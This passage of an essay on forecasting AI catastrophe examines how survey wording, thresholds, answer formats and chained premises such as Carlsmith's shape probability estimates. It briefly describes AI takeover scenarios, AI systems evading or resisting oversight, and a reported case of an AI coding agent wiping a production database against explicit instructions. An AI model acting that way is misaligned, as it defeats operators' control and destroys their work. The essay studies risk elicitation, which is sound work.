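The XPT's thresholds are based on how many people die or survive, but many people who worry about AI are more afraid that humanity will lose control of its future. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people worried about AI and sceptics in what it called an adversarial collaboration. Its definition of existential catastrophe was slightly broader than extinction, because it included an "unrecoverable collapse", in which either the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million. The collapse had to begin before 2100 and last at least a million years.

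One reader objected that this definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from an AI takeover. He thought the economy would probably grow enormously after a takeover, and that the AI systems might well keep some people alive. In one of his scenarios, AI systems seize power by force, kill hundreds of millions of people and leave the survivors a tiny share of the world's resources. In another, they gain legal rights, compete peacefully in the economy and end up owning almost everything. Humanity loses control of its future in both scenarios, but neither meets the definition. If this reader put the probability of a catastrophic takeover at 40%, his answer to the organisers' question would be about 10%.

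The organisers wanted to include any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, as the philosopher Toby Ord does, but they could not find satisfactory criteria for a permanent dystopia. They also tried a question about AI displacing humans from power, but acknowledged that it would count a future in which people chose to defer to AI advisers and benefited. The reader suggested asking whether the AI systems in charge had the power to kill or torture people easily. This is closer to what he fears than a population figure is, but a judge would have to assess a power that the systems might never use.

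The reader was giving his own view, and the organisers thought their definition covered much of the risk that the worried participants saw. But if some respondents share his expectations, a low probability for extinction or collapse does not show that they think AI is safe.

Policymakers often use the term "loss of control" for takeovers and similar events, and it is no easier to define. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares two official definitions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts, applies the term only when AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control".

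Stix and colleagues apply both definitions to a real case, in which an AI coding system wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. This arguably meets the European definition, but it does not meet the other, because people easily regained control. A forecaster using the European definition could therefore say that loss of control has already happened, while one using the other could give it a very low probability.

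To make the term more precise, Stix and colleagues searched 130 publications and found 12 scenarios concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They sort such events into three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain, and costs less than about $1.4 billion.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, as in human extinction.

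The degrees are meant to reflect both how much harm an event does and how hard it is to stop. Two readers could check whether an event passed a threshold in dollars. But Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate to measure both, so their figures cannot distinguish a huge disaster that ends quickly from a smaller one that nobody can stop. They also excluded the gradual disempowerment of humanity because it was too uncertain.

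That exclusion matters because control could slip away without any obvious event. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes the International AI Safety Report's distinction between active and passive loss of control. In the active kind, AI systems evade or resist human oversight. In the passive kind, people hand important decisions to AI because they trust it or because their competitors are doing the same. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) also describes a loss of control that builds up through drift and dependency. Forecasters cannot say whether such a gradual loss has happened by 2050 unless the organiser chooses a measurable point at which it counts.

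*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that most writers on the subject never say what control is. The paper defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for example if AI disrupts the systems they depend on for food. Such losses have been possible for a long time, so the definition is too broad to serve as a forecasting question by itself. The paper also points out that control always belongs to someone and exists at some level, so a forecasting question should specify both.

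### Scope neglect

A precise threshold helps only if respondents pay attention to it. Scope neglect is the tendency to give similar answers about things of very different size. In an experiment from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. One group read that this would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The groups' average answers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively.

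People can give almost the same probability for an event even when the time allowed for it doubles. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe a test of this that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed. Ordinary forecasters gave a 40% chance that the Assad regime in Syria would fall within three months, and a 41% chance that it would fall within six. Superforecasters adjusted much more for the longer period, giving 15% and 24%.

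Forecasts of nuclear war allow a rough test using death tolls. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. Participants in the XPT had answered the same question for a death toll of more than 10% of humanity by 2050.

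| Deaths from nuclear weapons within five years | Superforecasters | Nuclear experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 million, by 2045 | 1% | 5% |
| More than 10% of humanity, by 2050 | 1.83% | 3.4% |

The second event requires about 80 times as many deaths as the first, more than the combined population of the United States and Russia. Yet the superforecasters' median probability for the second event was nearly twice their median for the first, and the experts' median for the second was about two-thirds of their median for the first. The second event's later deadline does not explain this, because if we spread each probability evenly over the years, the superforecasters still gave about 0.06% a year to the second event and 0.05% to the first.

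This is only suggestive evidence of scope neglect, because different people answered the two questions. The XPT also had only about a dozen nuclear experts, and it began less than four months after Russia invaded Ukraine, when fear of nuclear war may have been unusually high. The true probabilities might be closer together than the death tolls suggest, since a nuclear war that kills 10 million people could easily escalate.

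When the same people saw both thresholds, they distinguished between them clearly. The XPT's superforecasters gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100, but only a 0.074% chance that they would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. An organiser should therefore show each respondent all the thresholds together. Respondents may spread out their answers just because they see the thresholds side by side. The organiser could measure this effect by showing some respondents only one threshold and comparing the results.

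### Rewriting a vague question

Suppose an organiser starts with "How likely is it that AI will be catastrophic for humanity?" This leaves the severity, the cause and the date open. A version that two readers could resolve in the same way might be:

> How likely is it that, by the end of 2100, AI will have killed more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period? Count any deaths that would not have happened without an AI system's actions or someone's use of an AI system, whether or not anyone intended them. A war over AI technology counts only if it passes this test. Do not assume that AGI will be built.

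The same respondents should also see the question with a limit of 5,000 survivors, and with the dates 2030 and 2050.

These questions would miss a takeover that most people survive. An organiser who cares about that outcome could also ask how likely it is that, by the end of 2100, AI systems will have been able to overrule every national government for ten years in a row, with no group of people able to switch them off. The ten years stand in for "permanently", which nobody could verify. As a result, the question would count some takeovers that people later reverse and miss any that began after 2090.

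Before sending out a draft question, the organiser can write a dozen short descriptions of possible futures, including hard cases such as the war over chip factories. Two people who did not help write the question then decide separately which ones meet its definition of the outcome. Wherever they disagree, the wording needs more work.

### Two checks on the answers

Once the answers are in, the organiser can check them for consistency. The first check is that a subset may not be likelier than the whole. If every case of event A is also a case of event B, then

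P(A) ≤ P(B)

Extinction caused by AI cannot be more probable than extinction from any cause. Similarly, the XPT's AI extinction outcome cannot be more probable than its AI catastrophe outcome, because the population could not fall from eight billion to 5,000 by 2100 without more than 10% of people dying in some five-year period.

The second check is that an earlier date may not be likelier than a later one. Any catastrophe that has happened by 2050 will also have happened by 2100, so

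P(by 2050) ≤ P(by 2100)

The XPT's medians for AI pass both checks, but an organiser should also test each person's answers. If everyone in a group is consistent, the group's medians will be in the right order, but the medians can also be in the right order when a few people are inconsistent.

The medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for the total, even if each person's answers are consistent. Suppose one person gives 10% to extinction through misuse of AI and 0% to extinction through an AI takeover, a second person gives the reverse, and a third gives 0% to both. The median for each cause is 0%, but the median for the total is 10%.

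Even careful respondents make mistakes. Participants in the nuclear study by Williams and colleagues spent a median of nine hours on its two surveys. Yet some gave an overall probability of nuclear catastrophe that was higher than both their probability if a certain event happened and their probability if it did not, which is impossible. The organisers dropped answers that were incoherent in this way or that contradicted the written reasons. They removed fewer than 5% of the forecasts, but a third of the participants lost at least one. It would be better to point out the conflict while the respondent is still filling in the survey, since only the respondent knows which number to change.

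## Choosing the form of the answer: percentages, odds and answer boxes

Respondents can report how likely they think a catastrophe is by typing a percentage, completing the phrase "1 in ...", marking a line, picking from a list or dividing 100% among several boxes. People give very different answers in different forms, even though the forms are mathematically equivalent (2% is the same probability as 1 in 50). For tail events, the gap between forms can be larger than the disagreement between worried experts and sceptics.

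### The "1 in X" experiment

Alongside the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute put some of the tournament's questions to 912 college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US, according to Williams. They answered in percentages, and their medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he first wondered whether the institute had learned anything by asking the experts.

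The organisers then surveyed people from the same sample again, using a different form. Respondents first saw ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then estimated the chance of each catastrophe by filling in the X in "1 in X".

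| Group and form of answer | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, percentages | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts, percentages (AI experts for the AI question) | 6% | 3% |
| College graduates, percentages | 5% | 2% |
| College graduates, "1 in X" after ten examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The median for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. To enter the new median in the old percentage format, a respondent would have had to type 0.0000033%.

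The ratio between the two risks changed much less. The median for AI extinction was two-fifths of the median for all extinction when people answered in percentages, and half when they answered in odds. Perhaps people have some idea which risks are larger but little idea how large any of them is. That would help an organiser who only wants to rank risks, though one pair of medians is weak evidence for this.

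Karger thinks people who give a low number often do not know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. He mentions an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist, and then suggested about 15%.

It is tempting to conclude that the odds show what people really believe and the percentages are inflated. But 1 in 30 million is a very strong claim. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

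P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose someone has an argument that puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1 in 30 million. She is 99.9% sure of the argument, and would put the risk at 1% if it were wrong. The chance that the argument is wrong and extinction happens is then 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, which is 300 times the argument's figure. Ord and his co-authors had in mind physicists' calculations about the Large Hadron Collider. Members of the public filling in a survey are unlikely to have had an argument nearly as good, so their tiny numbers may be as far from a considered belief as their percentages were.

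### Separating the format from the examples

The organisers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell from this result which change lowered the answers. The respondents were also considering the questions for a second time, which might by itself have affected their answers.

A later variation suggests that the examples affect the answers. When the institute removed the rarest ones from the list, several respondents chose the lowest probability that remained. Both medians in the table also lie just below the 1-in-10-million chance of becoming president. Some people seem to have used the list as a scale and put extinction at the bottom. Karger says they may be badly calibrated, or may just have been trying to say that the risk is very low.

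To separate the two causes, an organiser could assign new participants at random to four groups:

1. Percentages, with no examples.
2. Percentages, with rare examples written as percentages (0.0003% for lightning).
3. "1 in X", with no examples.
4. "1 in X", with the same rare examples written as odds.

If groups 2 and 4 gave similar answers, far below those of groups 1 and 3, the examples would be responsible. If groups 3 and 4 both gave answers far below those of the other two, the format would be responsible. A fifth group could answer in odds after seeing only common events, such as rolling a five on a die, to show whether any examples lower the answers or only examples of rare events do.

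Such an experiment would show what changes the answers, but not which are more accurate. Every group should therefore also estimate some risks with known frequencies, such as the yearly chance of dying from a wasp sting.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment like this. In September 2024, Karger described a large study led by the institute's collaborator Pavel Atanasov on how people forecast events of low and moderate probability. The first few hundred participants were more accurate with some methods than with others, but Karger did not say which, and he warned that the difference might not last. The institute does not appear to have published the results.

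### Whether experts would change their answers

Karger also said in 2024 that the institute had not tried the second form on experts or superforecasters, and there seems to be no replication with either group. People therefore still disagree about whether the published expert figures are inflated.

Asking for percentages may lead experts to give higher probabilities for very unlikely events than asking for odds. Most percentages people see, such as those in election forecasts, lie between 1% and 99%, while odds are more often used for lotteries and freak accidents. A researcher who considers AI extinction extremely unlikely, but not impossible, may have no number in mind and look for one that sounds right. On a scale from 0 to 100, 5% sounds very low. But 1 in 20 sounds alarming next to a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, so the same researcher might write 1 in a million if asked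 for odds.

Katja Grace responds to this worry in the AI Impacts FAQ. She argues that someone who believed the risk was 0.0001%, and felt obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1 rather than 5. She would not be surprised if many of the 0% and 1% answers stood for tiny fractions of a percent, but correcting those would not change the median. Her argument is good if respondents start with a tiny number and round it, but weaker if they start with a feeling that the risk is small and then choose a number to express it, as Khan may have done. Those respondents could find 5% as natural a choice as 1%.

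Grace also asks how to interpret the higher answers if researchers who answered 5% really meant less than 1%. Many answered 10% or even 50%, and it would be strange if a lot of researchers sincerely believed the risk was above 10% but hardly any believed it was near 5%.

That argument defends the mean better than the median. On the first ESPAI extinction question, 47% of respondents in 2023 answered 10% or more. Suppose all of those answers were sincere and everyone else really meant one in a million. The median would then be one in a million, because a small majority would have meant that, but the mean would still be at least 4.7%. Such a sharply divided field is not very plausible, but the percentages alone cannot rule it out.

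She also says that, as far as she knows, the effect has appeared only once and nobody has shown that the lower answers are more reliable. She adds that if people lowered their estimates whenever they came across other rare risks, those who had thought a lot about advanced AI should give lower figures, because they have had more time to do so. But they gave similar or somewhat higher figures. This argument is weak, because people can read about AI for years without learning the odds of being struck by lightning.

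The XPT provides some evidence that specialists can use percentages far below 1%. The median forecast for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.0001% among superforecasters and 0.02% among AI experts. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that zeros made up between 3% and 6% of the answers on four of the tournament's extinction questions, and that most of them came from superforecasters. A forecaster who writes 0.0001% for 2030 might still settle on a round percentage for 2100.

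Experts had often formed a view on AI risk before anyone asked them for a number, and superforecasters regularly work with probabilities, so both groups would probably change their answers less than the public did. But the public's answers changed so much that a far smaller effect would still be serious. If the new form lowered the AI experts' answers by a factor of 1,000, rather than the public's 600,000, their median would fall from 3% to about 1 in 33,000.

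### Anchoring and the overestimation of rare risks

Both sides of this dispute are talking about anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, demonstrated it with a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

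Those medians differ by a factor of less than two. Anchoring can have a much larger proportional effect on very small probabilities. Moving from almost nothing to 2% is a short step on a scale from 0 to 100, but it multiplies the probability by many thousands. In the "1 in X" form, X has no upper limit, so a respondent can lower the probability by just as large a factor.

People also tend to overestimate rare risks whose true frequency is known. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked participants how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. Participants overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. Tornadoes killed about 90 people a year, and the typical estimate was about 560. Botulism killed about two, and the typical estimate was about 180. The answers were also affected by anchoring. Participants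 who were told as a starting point that electrocution killed 1,000 people a year generally gave lower estimates for the other causes than those who were told that road accidents killed 50,000.

People overestimated botulism by a factor of about 90. If they overestimated AI extinction by as much, an answer of 2% would correspond to a belief of about 0.02%, still thousands of times higher than 1 in 30 million. The factor for AI may well be different, but ordinary overestimation seems too small to explain the whole gap between the two surveys.

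Practice and money do not remove the bias. In *Expectation formation in an evolving game of uncertainty*, Foster, Frijters and colleagues (2018) had participants bet on one of five cars in each of six animated races. During each race, the researchers asked participants how many times out of 1,000 their car would win from its current position. They compared the answers with the true probability, which they found by simulating the rest of the race many times. Participants' estimates were too high when their car had little chance and too low when it was likely to win, and improved only slightly with experience. Participants who felt less sure of their estimates also adjusted them less when the true odds changed.

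Expertise in probability may not remove it either. According to Foster and colleagues, Preston and Baratta found the same pattern in 1948 among university teachers of mathematics, statistics and psychology, most of them professors. They knew the true odds but still behaved as if low probabilities were higher. However, neither experiment closely resembles estimating the chance of AI extinction. A whole number out of 1,000 cannot express any chance between zero and 0.1%, and much of the disagreement about AI lies in that range.

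Asking about extinction may also raise the probabilities people give. Morris explains that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but give them too much weight once asked about them. Karger and colleagues call this a Heisenberg effect, after the idea in physics that measuring something disturbs it. Changing the format would not solve this, because respondents have to think about extinction to answer in any format.

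### Five boxes and equal shares

The ESPAI's best-known question asks respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people doing this tend to start from an equal share for each category and then adjust too little. Their answers therefore depend on how the organiser has divided up the possibilities, an effect Fox and Clemen call partition dependence. In five studies, they found that the bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis were still prone to it.

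A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Let b be the respondent's real belief, n the number of boxes and w the weight given to an equal share. The stated probability is then

s = (1 − w) × b + w × (1/n)

With five boxes, the equal share is 20%. A respondent who believes the risk is 0.1%, and mixes that belief three to one with the equal share, will state

0.75 × 0.1% + 0.25 × 20% = 0.075% + 5% ≈ 5.1%

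Almost all of this comes from the number of boxes. A respondent who believed the risk was one in a million would state 5.0%, and one who believed it was 0.1% but had ten boxes to fill would state about 2.6%.

The result is close to the ESPAI's median of 5%, but only because the example uses a weight of one quarter. If everyone gave that much weight to an equal split across the boxes, nobody would put less than 5% in the worst box. In 2023, 42% of respondents put less than that, so the weight would have to vary a good deal from person to person.

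The three extinction questions that Grace and colleagues asked are a better test because they had no boxes to fill in. Their medians were still 5% or 10%, so a survey can produce such figures without five boxes.

A single weight on the equal share cannot turn a belief of 0.1% into the median answer of 5% on both the direct question and the one with five boxes. If the direct question is treated as having two outcomes, catastrophe or no catastrophe, the equal share is 50%, and a weight of only one tenth gives an answer of about 5%. With five boxes, the same weight gives only about 2%. Assuming a different weight for each question would fit both medians, but with that much freedom the model could fit almost any result.

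The mean answers are more consistent with partition dependence. The mean was lower for the worst of the five boxes than for the first direct question, as we would expect if people drift towards 20% when given five boxes and towards 50% when asked directly. However, the two questions also differ in other ways, so the boxes may not be the reason.

An organiser could test for partition dependence by giving random groups the same description of the catastrophe but dividing the remaining outcomes into one, four or nine boxes. If the probability given to the catastrophe fell as the number of other boxes rose, partition dependence would be the likely cause. The catastrophe would have to stay in a single box, because people tend to give an event a higher total probability when they see its parts listed separately.

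### How the ESPAI's formats changed its dates

There is direct evidence that the form of a question affects AI researchers' answers, though it comes from forecasts of dates. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents how likely high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was within fixed numbers of years, such as 10, 20 and 50. They asked the other half when the probability of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Both groups were estimating how the probability of HLMI rises over time, so the form of the question should not have affected their answers.

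In the 2023 survey, some people were given fixed years and asked how likely high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was by each one. They gave it a 50% chance within 34 years. Others were given fixed probabilities and asked when HLMI would reach each one, and they gave it a 50% chance within 17 years. Fixed years also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The 2023 survey's headline date of 2047 combines the two groups. If the organisers had used only one form, they would have published a date of about 2057 with fixed years or about 2040 with fixed probabilities.

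The gap between the dates for all tasks and for all occupations was even wider, at 69 years, and it had also exceeded sixty years in 2016 and 2022. Before answering about all occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated, and they may have anchored their answer about all occupations on that job.

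The organisers also tried a third approach, asking researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they began working in it. Extrapolating from the answers gave a median of 19 more years, compared with 24 years for all tasks and 93 for all occupations. Format alone does not explain these differences, because one area of AI is narrower than all human work, and only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Still, asking only one of these questions would not have revealed how much the answers varied between them.

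The differences are factors of two to five, far smaller than 600,000. They show that AI experts' answers also depend on the format, but they do not show how researchers would handle odds of one in a million.

Karger and colleagues propose that forecasters choose their own cut-off points instead of assigning probabilities to boxes that the organiser has drawn. For a pandemic, a forecaster would state a death toll that has a 1% chance of being exceeded, and another that has a 0.1% chance. Removing the boxes removes one source of partition dependence. But this is a fixed-probability format, and in the ESPAI's questions about dates, respondents gave systematically different answers in that format than with fixed years. The format also works only for outcomes that come in amounts, such as deaths or dates, and not for a yes-or-no question such as whether humanity will go extinct.

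### Comparing the practical options

**Percentages and odds.** Most people know percentages well, but percentages below 1% need decimals. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that frequencies, such as 3 in every 10,000, may be more useful at that level. It warns against the "1 in X" form when people have to compare several risks, since some will think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. A respondent could make the same mistake when filling in X. Asking "how many chances in a billion?" avoids this because a larger number then means a larger risk. However, few people have an intuitive sense of a billion.

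Research on weather forecasts leaves open whether to ask for percentages or frequencies. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) reports that people in a 2009 study by Joslyn and Nichols understood a forecast better as a probability than as a frequency, contrary to earlier studies. In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to issue a warning for winds above 20 knots. They made few errors when shown the probability that the wind would exceed 20 knots, but far more when shown the probability that it would stay below. By analogy, an organiser should probably ask for the chance of extinction rather than the chance of survival. But these participants were reading someone else's probability, whereas experts would have to produce their own.

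Frequencies are also hard to picture when the event is rare. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes how medical experts estimated thousands of probabilities about cancer of the oesophagus. They found it very hard to picture a hundred patients with a particular set of characteristics, because the disease is uncommon in the Netherlands. Picturing a million possible futures for humanity would be harder still. Researchers also asked the experts to compare events with lotteries, but this was slow, and the experts often found the situations hard to imagine.

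**Marking a line.** The same experts tried marking their answers on a horizontal line labelled 0, 0.5 and 1. They were uncomfortable with how little guidance it gave, and seemed to space their marks to look neat. The line also has too little room for tail events, since 0.1% on a 20-centimetre line is only a fifth of a millimetre from the end.

A logarithmic scale gives the same distance to every factor of ten. If the 20-centimetre line runs from 1 in 100 million up to certainty, each factor of ten takes up 2.5 centimetres, and 0.1% is 7.5 centimetres from the top. But the organiser's choice of the lowest value also sets the midpoint, which is 1 in 10,000 on this line and 1 in 1,000 on a line that stops at 1 in a million. Respondents who drift towards the middle would therefore give answers ten times as high on the second line.

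High probabilities also get very little space, with 50% less than a centimetre from 100%. A scale based on the logarithm of the odds, log₁₀(p / (1 − p)), solves this by placing 99.9% as far above 50% as 0.1% is below it. Most respondents would need the scale labelled in ordinary percentages.

In a comment on Morris's post, Stan Pinsent suggested asking people to choose an order of magnitude first (1 in 10 to 1 in 100, 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and so on) and then narrow it down. This makes respondents think in factors of ten before they settle on a number, and they don't need to know anything about lightning. The organiser still has to choose where the list ends, and people may avoid the ranges at either end.

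**Comparison with known risks.** The Forecasting Research Institute planned in 2023 to test a method from psychophysics, the study of how people perceive quantities such as loudness. Respondents would say whether a catastrophe was more or less likely than a known risk. Karger tried something similar when he asked the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. When he told her the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000.

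In this case the comparison raised her estimate and made it more accurate, so comparisons with known risks do not always lower estimates. But lightning and wasps are similar enough for the risk of one to help in estimating the risk of the other, and neither has much to do with AI. An organiser who uses comparisons should give different respondents different lists. If the median rises whenever the rarest example is left out, the answers depend largely on the list.

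A list of percentages is quick to answer, but unlike an empty box, it may suggest to respondents which answers are normal. For example, a list might start at 0.0001%, 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1% and 0.5%, include every whole percentage from 1% to 10%, and continue in steps of five to 100%. It would have fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could make a low answer seem more reasonable. A list in steps of ten could have the opposite effect, because it would offer nothing between 0% and 10%.

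Whatever form the answer takes, the organiser should ask people who enter zero what they mean by it. Some may believe the event is impossible, while others may want a number smaller than they know how to write. A short follow-up, such as "Is it less likely than 1 in a million?", would distinguish the two groups.

### Asking in two formats

No format has a record of producing accurate probabilities for events like AI extinction. The best course available is probably to ask each person in two formats and let them deal with any conflict:

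1. Ask for a percentage in an empty box, with no examples.
2. After some unrelated questions, ask about the same event in the form "1 in X". Half the respondents should get the two formats in the opposite order.
3. Convert both answers into both formats and show them side by side.
4. If they differ by more than a factor of three, ask which is closer to what the person believes, allow a new answer, and ask for a reason.
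5. Keep the original answers as well as the revised one.

A respondent might read:

> You answered 2%, which is 1 in 50. You also answered 1 in 1,000,000, which is 0.0001%. The first is 20,000 times the second. Which is closer to your view, or would you like to give a different answer?

Asking for a reason matters because some people will just split the difference. The midpoint between these two answers is about 1% if the respondent thinks in percentages, but about 1 in 7,000 if they think in factors of ten, so even a compromise depends on the format.

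Parts of this procedure have some support. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends giving readers a statistic in several formats, to limit the unintended effects of any one format. Pinsent proposed showing forecasters what their answers imply and letting them revise them. For example, someone who gives 1% to extinction from all biological causes and 0.8% to extinction from natural pandemics would be told that they have attributed 80% of the biological risk to natural pandemics.

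The whole procedure seems untested for AI catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute had answers in both forms from the same members of the public, but has not reported asking them to choose between the two. Asking them would have addressed Grace's doubt about whether people would stay with the lower numbers.

Even if respondents settle on one figure, it might be wrong. To check, an organiser can take them through the same steps for a few rare risks with known frequencies. If their revised answers are closer to the truth than either of their first answers, that is some reason to prefer their revised answers about AI as well. If they are no closer, or if many respondents cannot choose, the organiser should publish the results from both formats, even when they are several orders of magnitude apart.

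## Breaking the catastrophe into a chain of steps

An expert who has no idea how likely an AI catastrophe is may still have views on whether companies will build AI systems that make their own plans, or whether governments would shut down a dangerous one in time. In decomposition, the organiser breaks the catastrophe into parts like these, the expert estimates the probability of each, and the organiser combines the answers into one probability. The result depends heavily on how many parts the organiser chooses, and on whether they are steps that must all happen or alternative ways the catastrophe could happen.

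### The chain rule

If a catastrophe needs three steps, its probability is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The vertical bar means "assuming", so the last term is the probability of C if A and B have already happened. Suppose a traveller has a 20% chance of a late first flight, a 50% chance of missing her connection if it is late, and a 30% chance of finding no seat on a later plane if she misses it. Her chance of being stranded is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 3%. The 30% has to describe days when planes run late rather than ordinary days, because a storm that delays her flight will also delay other passengers who want the same seats.

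The rule is exact for any number of steps. If the answer is wrong, either the figures were wrong or the event could happen without some of the steps.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) built the best-known chain of this kind for AI. It covers one type of existential catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power over people would let them do. Carlsmith calls them APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems.

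| Premise, assuming the earlier ones | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek unintended power are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
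| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith warned readers not to rely heavily on these numbers. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. When he assigned low and high probabilities to the premises, their product ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

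In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, but gave no new figures for the premises. In a reply to a reviewer, he wrote that he was considering a higher figure for premise 5, because AI systems that have already done a trillion dollars of damage may also be able to take over. Raising that premise alone from 40% to 78% would bring the product to 10%.

### What the reviewers gave

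Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own figures, and twelve let it publish their answers. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters about the same premises. The table compares Carlsmith's figures with the superforecasters' medians and those of four reviewers: the philosophers David Thorstad and Ben Levinstein, and the AI researchers Ben Garfinkel and Daniel Kokotajlo.

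| Premise | Thorstad | Garfinkel | Super-forecasters | Carlsmith | Levinstein | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 75% | 30% | 80% | 65% | 75% | 77% |
| 2. Incentives | 20% | 80% | 90% | 80% | 65% | 90% |
| 3. Hard to make safe | 0.1% | 15% | 58% | 40% | 65% | 75% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 30% | 50% | 25% | 65% | 80% | 90% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 0.5% | 30% | 5% | 40% | 50% | 95% |
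| 6. Catastrophe | 98% | 75% | 40% | 95% | 90% | 98% |
| Product | 0.00002% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 5% | 11% | 44% |
| Overall estimate given | 0.00002% | 0.4% | 1% | 5% | 12% | 65% |

Another reviewer, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave more than 77%, almost four million times Thorstad's figure. A chain of steps shows where such people disagree, even if it doesn't make them agree. Thorstad thought APS systems were more likely by 2070 than Carlsmith did. Most of the gap between their overall estimates comes from premises 3 and 5, where Carlsmith's figures are 400 and 80 times as high as Thorstad's.

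Asking only for the total can also hide disagreement, because two people can reach the same total for opposite reasons. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both ended at about 2%. Wallace gave 10% to APS systems being feasible by 2070 and 95% to premise 4, while the engineer gave 90% and 10%. If APS systems became feasible tomorrow, Wallace's total would rise tenfold and the engineer's would barely change.

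The last two rows match for most people, but not for the superforecasters or Kokotajlo. Part of the superforecasters' gap may come from arithmetic, because multiplying a group's medians does not give the median of its members' products. Suppose three forecasters give two steps probabilities of 90% and 10%, 10% and 90%, and 20% and 20%. The median for each step is 20%, and multiplying the medians gives 4%. But the forecasters' own products are 9%, 9% and 4%, with a median of 9%. An organiser can avoid this discrepancy by multiplying each person's answers before combining them.

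That can't explain Kokotajlo's figures, because they come from one person. He thought catastrophe was about 1.5 times as likely as his own steps implied, and he objected to the method, among other things, because chains of this kind produce answers that are too low.

### How errors multiply

Suppose every probability in a six-step chain is a tenth too low, for example 58.5% where it should be 65%. An error of that size would be hard to notice in a single answer, but multiplying the six steps together gives a result that is only 0.9^6, or about 53%, of the correct value. Carlsmith's 5.1% would become 2.7%.

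Errors in the answers partly cancel when some are too high and others too low. If each of six answers is typically off by a factor of 1.25, and each is independently as likely to be too high as too low, their product is typically off by a factor of about 1.7. If all six are off in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of about 3.8. An organiser should therefore worry most about anything that biases every answer in the same direction.

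### The multiple-stage fallacy

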